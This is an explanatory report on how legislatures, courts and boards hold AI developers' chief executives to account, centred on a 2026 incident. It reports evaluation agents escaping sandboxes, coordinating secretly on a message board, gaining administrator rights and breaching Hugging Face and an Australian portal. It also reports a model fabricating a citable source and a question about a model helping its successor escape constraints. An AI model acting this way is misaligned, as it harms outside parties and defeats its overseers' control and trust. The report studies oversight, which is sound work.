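# How chief executives of AI developers are held to account for safety decisions

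## What it means to hold a chief executive to account for AI safety

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The safety of their models largely depends on a few decisions that the chief executive makes or approves: whether to train a new model and with what precautions, whether employees may use it before release, when to release it, when to stop a test or training run that has gone wrong, and what to tell the public and any victims afterwards. No single institution oversees these decisions, but legislatures, courts, regulators, shareholders, boards and outside testers each have some power over the people who make them.

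Holding a chief executive to account for AI safety can mean requiring them to explain their decisions, disclose information, or bear consequences. An executive can face any one of these without the others.

An executive has to explain a decision when someone with the right to question them asks for reasons. Legislators do this at hearings, and lawyers do it when they examine a witness under oath. A subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents, gives these questions force because anyone who defies it risks punishment for contempt. An executive who explains badly may still face nothing worse than unfavorable press coverage.

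Disclosure puts facts on record even when no one has thought to ask for them. Some laws require AI developers to publish safety documents or report incidents, and stock-market rules require listed companies to tell investors about serious risks. Outside evaluators and whistleblowers can also reveal facts that management would rather keep private.

The consequences for an executive can include losing a job, money or liberty. A board can dismiss its chief executive. Shareholders can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers, arguing that those directors or officers failed to set up and heed a system for reporting serious risks. Governments can sue executives, though they often sue only the company, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Under certification, the executive signs a statement that a report is true or a safety programme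 is working, and is personally liable if the statement is knowingly false.

Penalties usually depend on the other two working first. A court can hardly punish an executive for ignoring a danger without records or testimony showing what the executive knew. The way a developer divides the work of recommending, deciding and reviewing therefore matters a good deal.

### Who decides at OpenAI

A safety framework is a published document that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

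OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Models at either level must have adequate safeguards before release, but only Critical models must also have them during development. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

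Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has added rules for decisions made before release or after an accident. The table lists them beside the original release rule.

| Decision at OpenAI | Who raises it or recommends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model with High capability | The Safety Advisory Group, which can favour approval, more testing or stronger protection | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the advice |
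| Move a model from research to internal use, or from internal use to release | Reviewers, in a safety review that OpenAI requires at each stage | OpenAI; the Safety Advisory Group may also look at the result |
| Stop a run that sets off the most serious kind of alarm | Automated monitors, which page safety, security and research staff | The staff on call, who should pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
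| Investigate an incident that may call for disclosure | Researchers who notice it | Senior safety and alignment leaders |

The stage-by-stage reviews come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November. OpenAI wrote there that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations and that the board committee may oversee them. This wording leaves open which determinations either body will examine.

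It is also somewhat unclear who prepares these recommendations. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The company can also change its own rules. On 18 August it announced that it would extend the framework, a change that Axios described as a rewrite of a document dating mostly from 2023 (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

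### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No one had told the models to do this. The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do, and ran them as agents that could operate a computer over many steps. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that was supposed to keep it away from the open internet and the other agents. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks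 the agents mentioned in messages to one another were among those 198.

A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the test, contributed less.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did or noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on an internal software server, then reached the internet through it | Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
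| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
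| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet, built a new message board, shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Continued to act against OpenAI's own research network | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data |
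| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led staff to the connection on 20 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face had found and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after OpenAI came forward that he saw no malicious intent. By then, Hugging Face's staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The evaluation organisation METR, which examined the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, counted more than 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

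The rows before 8 July are the important ones for accountability. People at OpenAI came across the agents' unauthorised activity three times: a research-side team in late May, the on-call responders on 27 June, and the responders who handled the failed server on 5 July. OpenAI wrote that on 5 and 6 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". That is hard to reconcile with the entry for 27 June, when responders had already linked the activity to a message board. Either their finding was not passed up in the next eight days, or it was and the people who received it failed to see what it meant. OpenAI's chronology does not show which. The timeline in its shorter public summary skips from 26 June to 4 July, so it omits the advice to let the run continue.

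It is also unclear when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned of any of this. OpenAI wrote in the technical report's account of the response that teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the company had identified the scope of the activity, so those reports began no earlier than 19 July. That account gives no date for Altman himself, and OpenAI's account of May, June and early July mentions only teams, responders and the leaders of incident response.

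### What OpenAI admits and what others allege

OpenAI accepts that its models got around its controls, that "some early signals" could with hindsight have led to an earlier response, and that its monitoring had gaps. In its post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, such as employees' use of internal coding agents and large training runs, and had not extended it to every run in which a model could use tools. It estimated that the wider monitoring it has since adopted uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

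This last admission may matter more for a chief executive than the missed alerts. A responder on a Saturday night can misjudge an alarm, but choosing which runs to monitor is a spending decision, and decisions of that size usually belong to management. OpenAI did not attribute the gap to any person's decision.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is plausible, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely. Still, the result supports the view that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with methods within its reach.

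OpenAI does not accept that it was reckless. It called the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that adopted one another's goals. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opened an investigation, wrote to Altman on 9 September of evidence that OpenAI had known about the agents' "rogue behavior" and had continued the tests regardless (quoted in MeriTalk, 2026).

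Hawley is right that OpenAI knew if "OpenAI" means some of its employees. By the company's own account, the entry for 27 June shows that some of them did. It does not establish that senior managers knew. Hawley relied in part on METR's assessment, but METR looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July, did not review OpenAI's own investigation and, as MeriTalk notes, did not determine when the company became aware of the agents' behaviour. Hawley acknowledged that limit and asked OpenAI for a complete timeline with timestamps and its reasons for continuing the tests.

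California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the defendants as OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 others whom the state has yet to name. Altman is not a named defendant.

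### Deciding when to tell the public

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Its other disclosures were much slower. The dated account of the May and June warnings appeared with the technical report in late August. On 16 September the company published rules for disclosing such incidents, along with six that it had not reported before. One had happened eleven months earlier, in October 2025, when a model that could not find the information it needed for a test uploaded a file to a public hosting service and then tried to cite it as a source, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

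Other developers had similar delays. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Google disclosed on 18 September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies the previous May.

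Under OpenAI's new rules, its own senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a report needs further investigation. The company has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until such criteria exist, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company that reports few incidents actually has few.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

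Chief executives can also use the same discretion to be cautious, as OpenAI's response to the incident shows. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model responsible, and of models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Part of the reason was a determination on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development.

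On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced safety concerns. In its November post, the company cited Astra as an example of how it holds back models that need more time to meet its standards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a conference that month that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap. At the same event, Altman called for more caution across the industry. By then, OpenAI had ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, citing safety concerns.

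On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. No incident had forced the decision. The delay would last at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was not satisfactory. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his reason: "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

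The details suggest that Anthropic made substantive changes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens who had already moved, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on later ones, and paused the general release of new advanced models.

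Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A sceptic could answer that a company has given up little it cannot take back if it sets its own standard, judges its own progress and picks its own end date. Both seem to me fair readings of the evidence. The first has some support, since OpenAI wrote of great expense and lost research time, and Amodei of "costly delays".

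Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the safety delay, only eleven days after they were listed. One day's trading is weak evidence, since the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and there were rumours of an unrelated announcement on encryption. Still, a newly listed AI company was able to announce a safety delay without immediately losing market value.

Neither chief executive has argued that voluntary restraint is enough. In the same essay, Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments and government power to halt development of models too powerful to contain. He also urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train later ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Altman and Brockman published an essay hours later supporting limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people.

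## Compelling executives to testify: the powers, and how they have been used on AI companies

The companies chose the timing and wording of most of the disclosures made in 2026. A legislature can take away some of that choice by compelling a chief executive to testify, but Congress has so far made little use of this power on AI safety. All known appearances by Altman and Amodei before congressional committees were voluntary. The New York City Council, by contrast, had to threaten a frontier developer with court action before the company would send anyone.

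### How a congressional committee compels a witness

Congress can investigate because it makes laws. *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities* (Garvey, 2021) describes the power as a way to gather the information Congress needs to oversee existing laws or to judge whether it needs new ones. A committee can therefore only investigate subjects within its remit on which Congress could legislate, and AI safety easily qualifies.

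The process usually starts with a letter from the committee's chair inviting a named person to appear on a given date. Most executives accept, partly because they know a subpoena may follow. House and Senate rules give committees the subpoena power, and each committee's own rules determine who may use it. Many House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while Senate chairs more often need a committee vote or the consent of the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party.

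A committee acts through its chair or by majority vote. Members of the minority party therefore cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena on their own, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. They can write letters and hope that the publicity produces an answer.

Subpoenaed documents may be more useful than testimony for examining safety decisions. An executive may have forgotten what a team reported, but the message should still exist. Destroying records that a committee is seeking can be obstruction, which is a separate crime.

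Witnesses who fear prosecution can rely on the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. It doesn't protect companies, so Altman could use it to decline a question, but OpenAI could not use it to withhold its incident logs. A committee can still compel a witness to answer if two-thirds of its members vote to seek a court order granting immunity, which prevents prosecutors from using the testimony against the witness. Committees are wary of doing this because it can jeopardise a later prosecution. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair, largely because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced other witnesses.

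An executive who lies to a committee can be prosecuted under two laws. Perjury is deliberately saying something material under oath that the speaker does not believe to be true. The false-statements law covers material lies told to a committee's investigation, even when the speaker is not under oath. Each offence carries up to five years in prison, and each is hard to prove. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true, and that the questioner has to press for a clearer one. "I do not recall" is even harder to disprove, because it is a claim about the witness's own memory. The oath is therefore most useful to a questioner who already has the relevant documents.

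### Letters, briefings, interviews and hearings

Congress has obtained most of its information from AI companies in ways that carry little risk for the person answering.

| Form | Must the executive take part? | Oath | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with questions | No | No | Written answers, if any come |
| Private meeting or briefing | No | Normally no | Often no transcript |
| Transcribed interview | No, though a subpoena may follow a refusal | Sometimes | Transcript of a closed session |
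| Deposition | Yes, if the committee has issued a subpoena | Yes | Transcript of a closed session |
| Hearing | Yes, if the committee has issued a subpoena | If the chair requires it | Usually public testimony |

Transcribed interviews have become a common tool. The law firm Wiley explains in *Democrats Win Big* (2026) that they resemble depositions but have no formal rules of procedure and no outside judge readily available to settle disputes. Taking part is voluntary, but Wiley advises witnesses to take the interviews seriously because statements made in them have led to referrals to the Justice Department.

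A letter from minority members has the least force. The recipient does not have to answer it, and a false answer may not be a crime, because the false-statements law covers investigations conducted under a committee's authority.

### Contempt and the Steward Health Care case

Congress can use contempt to force compliance with a subpoena, punish the witness or remove an obstruction (Garvey, 2017, *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*). It has three ways of doing so.

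- Under inherent contempt, the House or Senate detains the witness itself. Neither has done this since 1935, although the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*, a shorter sketch of the same law, treats the power as still available, subject to practical limits.
- In a criminal contempt case, the committee votes, the full chamber votes, and the presiding officer sends the matter to the US attorney for the District of Columbia. A conviction carries between one and twelve months in prison and a fine.
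- In a civil case, Congress asks a federal court to order the witness to comply. Someone who then still refuses is defying a judge, who can impose fines or jail until they obey. A statute gives the Senate this route against private witnesses. The House has no equivalent statute and sues on the strength of its own vote.

Ralph de la Torre's case shows how far a committee can pursue a chief executive through the criminal route. He ran Steward Health Care, which had operated 31 hospitals in eight states before it declared bankruptcy in May 2024. The Senate health committee subpoenaed him to testify about his part in the collapse, but he did not attend the hearing on 12 September. CBS News reported that his lawyers argued the committee was threatening to prosecute him merely for asserting his constitutional rights.

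The committee disagreed, and on 19 September it adopted one resolution for civil enforcement and another for criminal contempt (Fortune, 2024). On 25 September the full Senate approved the criminal resolution by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objected (GBH, *Senate approves criminal contempt resolution against Steward Health Care CEO*, 2024). It was the Senate's first criminal contempt referral since 1971. Raymond and Knauth noted at the time that the Justice Department would decide whether to bring charges.

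The case seems to have stopped there. On 6 August 2026 the committee's two leading senators were still asking the department what had become of the referral (Cassidy and Sanders, 2026, *Cassidy and Sanders Letter to Acting AG Blanche*). By then it had been with the Justice Department for nearly four months under Biden and more than eighteen under Trump, so the delay is hard to blame on one party. Prosecutors may have preferred to wait for a separate criminal investigation of Steward by a Boston grand jury. Although no senator had voted against the referral, the Senate could not make prosecutors act on it.

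The Justice Department does sometimes prosecute contempt of Congress. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to Donald Trump, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying House subpoenas. An AI executive considering defying a subpoena would have to guess whether the department would prosecute, and the answer might depend on the company's ties to the administration.

### Parliaments and city councils

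National parliaments have similar powers at home but little power over people abroad. Committees of the British House of Commons can summon only people who are in the United Kingdom, and the House has not fined anyone for contempt since 1666. Australian Senate committees can also summon witnesses, and Australian law allows prison terms for contempt of parliament, but a chief executive in California can avoid these powers by staying out of Australia. The companies still have reasons to cooperate, because they want customers, data centres and favourable laws in these countries.

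A city council has authority only over the city's own affairs, though the companies it questions may be nearby. New York City's council can issue a subpoena on a matter that concerns the city. If the recipient ignores it, the council can ask the state's Supreme Court, which is a trial court in New York, to order compliance, and it doesn't need a federal prosecutor's agreement to do so.

### Altman and Amodei before Congress, 2023 to 2025

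Altman first testified on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee then chaired by Richard Blumenthal. He asked the senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Senators asked both men mostly about future dangers and possible laws, and there was not yet much of a record of safety decisions to ask about.

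Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing focused on economic competition, with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* described a low-key session in which all four executives urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, described a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and European regulation. Senators also raised cybersecurity and data privacy, but the executives' role was closer to lobbying than to giving evidence.

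### Private meetings and public letters in 2026

In 2026 Altman spoke to lawmakers mainly in private. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he visited Washington in June and urged them to fund testing by the Commerce Department rather than require government approval of models before release. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called their meeting very good and productive. Altman's advice is hard to reconcile with his 2023 proposal to license powerful models, since a licence is a form of prior approval. At a public hearing, a senator could have asked him what had changed his mind, but it is unclear whether anyone asked in private.

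Sam Altman was back in Washington in late July, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Mark Warner, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had invited him and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to meet, and Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). Altman discussed the breach and OpenAI's new models with lawmakers, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) reported that he then told reporters he supported federal AI legislation. The lawmakers may have learned a good deal, but the public has no transcript from which to judge, and later investigators have no record of these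 discussions to compare with any future testimony from Altman.

On 10 August Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent Johnson a letter from House Democrats asking for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would "answer questions under oath". The signatories wanted to know what had caused that summer's incidents, whether company failures or negligence had contributed, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. But only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could schedule such a hearing, and no chief executive of a frontier developer is known to have testified in the months that followed.

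The Democrats sent OpenAI their 23 questions on the same day, with a deadline of 24 August. One was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, and they also wanted internal logs of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI missed the deadline and handed over some of the logs on 31 August, according to Mother Jones. Casar complained to Altman that six days of supervised access for investigators OpenAI had picked (METR and Redwood Research) was no substitute for public release. The investigators' report and OpenAI's own had both appeared by then, so the company had published much more than the law required. It had not answered on Congress's terms, but it was not obliged to.

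Josh Hawley was better placed, as a Republican who chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee. In a letter dated 9 September, he asked Altman 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. He asked about the reasons for continuing the tests and about every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he also sought a wide range of internal documents and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report. OpenAI did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

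Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his own deadline. Krishnan's (2026) *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* focuses on one witness, Chris Painter, the president of METR. Painter told senators that agents now do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked for more public reporting of incidents. Hawley argued for product liability, and the hearing ended with no agreement on what to do next.

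The testimony was useful, but explaining why the tests continued required a witness from OpenAI, preferably one who had taken part in the decision. Hawley had rightly written to Altman as the person responsible, but Altman was not legally required to respond by the letter's deadline.

### The New York City Council

The New York City Council, by contrast, was ready to use its subpoena power. Its speaker, Julie Menin, threatened subpoenas when she sought witnesses for a hearing on 5 October, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta confirmed that they would attend, according to Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento*. All four sent executives to testify under oath, but none sent its chief executive. Menin subpoenaed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the part of Musk's SpaceX that makes the chatbot Grok, after it did not reply to the council's requests for Musk or another representative.

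SpaceXAI answered with a letter. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports Menin as saying that the company wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing. The hearing went ahead without it for nearly ten hours, and the council then announced that it would go to court. Two days later the company agreed to testify, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*, so no judge had to rule on the subpoena.

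Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who leads SpaceX's global government affairs, appeared by video on 16 October. She described a company focused on safety, but Menin dismissed her evidence as neither satisfactory nor credible (El Diario NY's *Nueva York exige respuestas claras a SpaceX* (2026)). Menin countered with the testimony of Devin Kim, an early employee who said the company regarded "tasteful" nudes as acceptable output, and with her own finding that Grok would generate sexualised images of her within seconds. Menin therefore had evidence to test the answers against, which the House Democrats largely lacked.

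The episode is some evidence that compulsion works. A council with no authority over national AI policy got a company then worth more than $2 trillion to appear within about three weeks of the subpoena, because the threat of a court order was credible. But the company sent a government-affairs executive, who appeared by video link. A company that can choose its own witness can comply without sending anyone who made the decisions.

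### The Australian inquiries

An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. After the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach, a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres sent Altman and Amodei written requests to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, said the two men "must front up" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Neither company sent anyone on that date. Both cited the short notice, and Anthropic asked for another day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026).

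A separate committee of both houses had more success on 6 October. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in person in Sydney and opened with an apology. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified by video that a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar intrusion into Australian government systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to appear. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* give Kwon's answers in some detail. His testimony was the fullest exchange any legislature had with a frontier developer that autumn about a particular safety failure.

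The table sets some of the year's questions beside the answers.

| Question | Who asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do the internal logs of the Hugging Face incident contain? | House Democrats, by letter, 10 August | OpenAI supplied some logs, a week late |
| Would the company hold back a model that fails internal or external safety tests? | Menin, to companies under oath, 5 October | OpenAI had written to the council that it tests models, strengthens security and monitors safeguards |
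| Why did OpenAI not tell Australia sooner? | Joint committee, 6 October | Kwon: "we wanted to understand more of the facts" first |
| Why did it not contact ministers directly? | Joint committee, 6 October | Kwon: people had treated it as a technical matter, which was "not good enough" |
| Would Australia have found the breach without OpenAI's email? | Joint committee, 6 October | Kwon agreed that it might not have |
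| Why did SpaceX dismiss Devin Kim? | New York City Council, 16 October | Castillo Madrid avoided the question |

OpenAI's written statement to New York describes what it does but does not promise to withhold a model that fails. Kwon's answers were better. He gave a reason for the delay and conceded that it was a poor one. He also committed OpenAI to a different rule, to notify an affected party even before it understands what happened. Compliance can be checked, and he gave an early example in which OpenAI told New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours.

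Kwon never said who had decided to wait. He explained that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation". The companies' witnesses in both countries spoke for their institutions, readily expressing regret and describing new procedures. The questions a chief executive would have to answer, about what they knew and what they decided, were largely not asked or were put to someone who could not fully answer them.

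### Jensen Huang's testimony on Nvidia and China

The year's hardest questioning of a technology chief executive was about chip exports to China, not model safety. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips developers use to train the most capable models, and US law restricts the export of its best chips to China. In the first three days of December, Congress questioned him about whether restricted chips had reached China anyway. It also asked about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation over suspected smuggling. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed she was a Chinese agent.

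On 1 December, leaders of two House committees interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath and behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said he heard "I do not recall" and "I don't know" more than any other phrases. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, but did not specifically say that Nvidia's were among them. Huang also said that he had regularly deleted messages, including those with President Trump, and would now keep them.

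The two committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Lawmakers said that Teter contradicted Huang, and Meeks said Teter had disclosed that Alice Huang had asked for a job representing Nvidia to the Chinese government, which Jensen Huang had left out (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). On 3 December Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee for more than three hours. When senators asked about the job request, this time he said that he had raised it with colleagues and that the company had decided against it.

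The sequence shows how compulsion, or the near certainty of it, can overcome a witness's poor memory. Separate interviews gave the committees two accounts to compare, and the public hearing let senators question Huang about the differences. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, also reminded him that he had personally told members of the committee that smuggling was not a problem. Daily Sabah reports that Huang also admitted that he had never told Nvidia's board about the relationship and that it had continued into early 2026, after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

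Both parties wanted these answers, and Republicans chaired the committees. This political support matters more than the small legal differences between the cases. Congress could have questioned Altman, OpenAI's head of security and the on-call responders in the same order about the events of May to July. But a suspected Chinese spy gave both parties a reason to act, whereas on safety many Republicans still shared the White House's preference for leaving it to the companies.

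Congressional committees were still seeking testimony about Nvidia. The House Intelligence Committee had asked Huang to a classified hearing on 9 December. The Senate Banking Committee, with no audible dissent, had approved a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to take effect if he failed to appear on 17 December.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. They will then have the power to compel testimony, which Casar lacked in August. After the election, Casar repeated that the chief executives of AI companies should testify under oath (Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*). Punchbowl News, quoted in Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'*, expects Democrats to question Altman and Amodei about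 their products.

*Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*, published in The National Law Review, reports that Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the expected chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has advertised for investigators and an adviser on AI security. It predicts that committees will seek documents and executive testimony on AI safety incidents, model testing and developer liability. Hawley will lose his chairmanship but may remain interested in the issue. Any subpoena the present House has issued will lapse when its term ends, and the new chairs will have to issue their own.

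AI safety will compete with other subjects for congressional committees' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they intend to investigate, and its entries from late November are mostly about Huang, Trump's part in Huang's reinstatement, and the government's use of surveillance technology. A committee that summons Altman to ask about political favours may spend little time on test environments.

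The Justice Department, which would receive any criminal contempt referral, remains under Trump until January 2029. Democrats who expect an executive to resist would do better to use the Senate's civil route, which does not depend on a prosecutor, and to start early, since a contested case can take a large part of a two-year Congress. Most executives will probably appear without resisting. The harder decisions for the new chairs will be whether to insist on the chief executive when a company offers someone else, and whether to obtain the incident logs before the hearing.

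## What executives' testimony achieved in other industries

Congress has several times questioned the heads of companies whose products or accidents killed people. Five of these hearings, held between 1994 and 2019, are a fair test of what testimony can do, because other investigations have since shown where the important facts came from. Most came from company records rather than the executives' answers, although the executives said a few things that could hardly have come from anyone else.

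### The tobacco executives, 1994 and 1998

The heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies appeared together on 14 April 1994 before a House subcommittee led by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Three weeks earlier, David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration, had told the same subcommittee that manufacturers might be controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted (Kessler, *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes*, 1994). Waxman had also released a 1983 Philip Morris study suggesting that nicotine was addictive and accused the company of suppressing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994).

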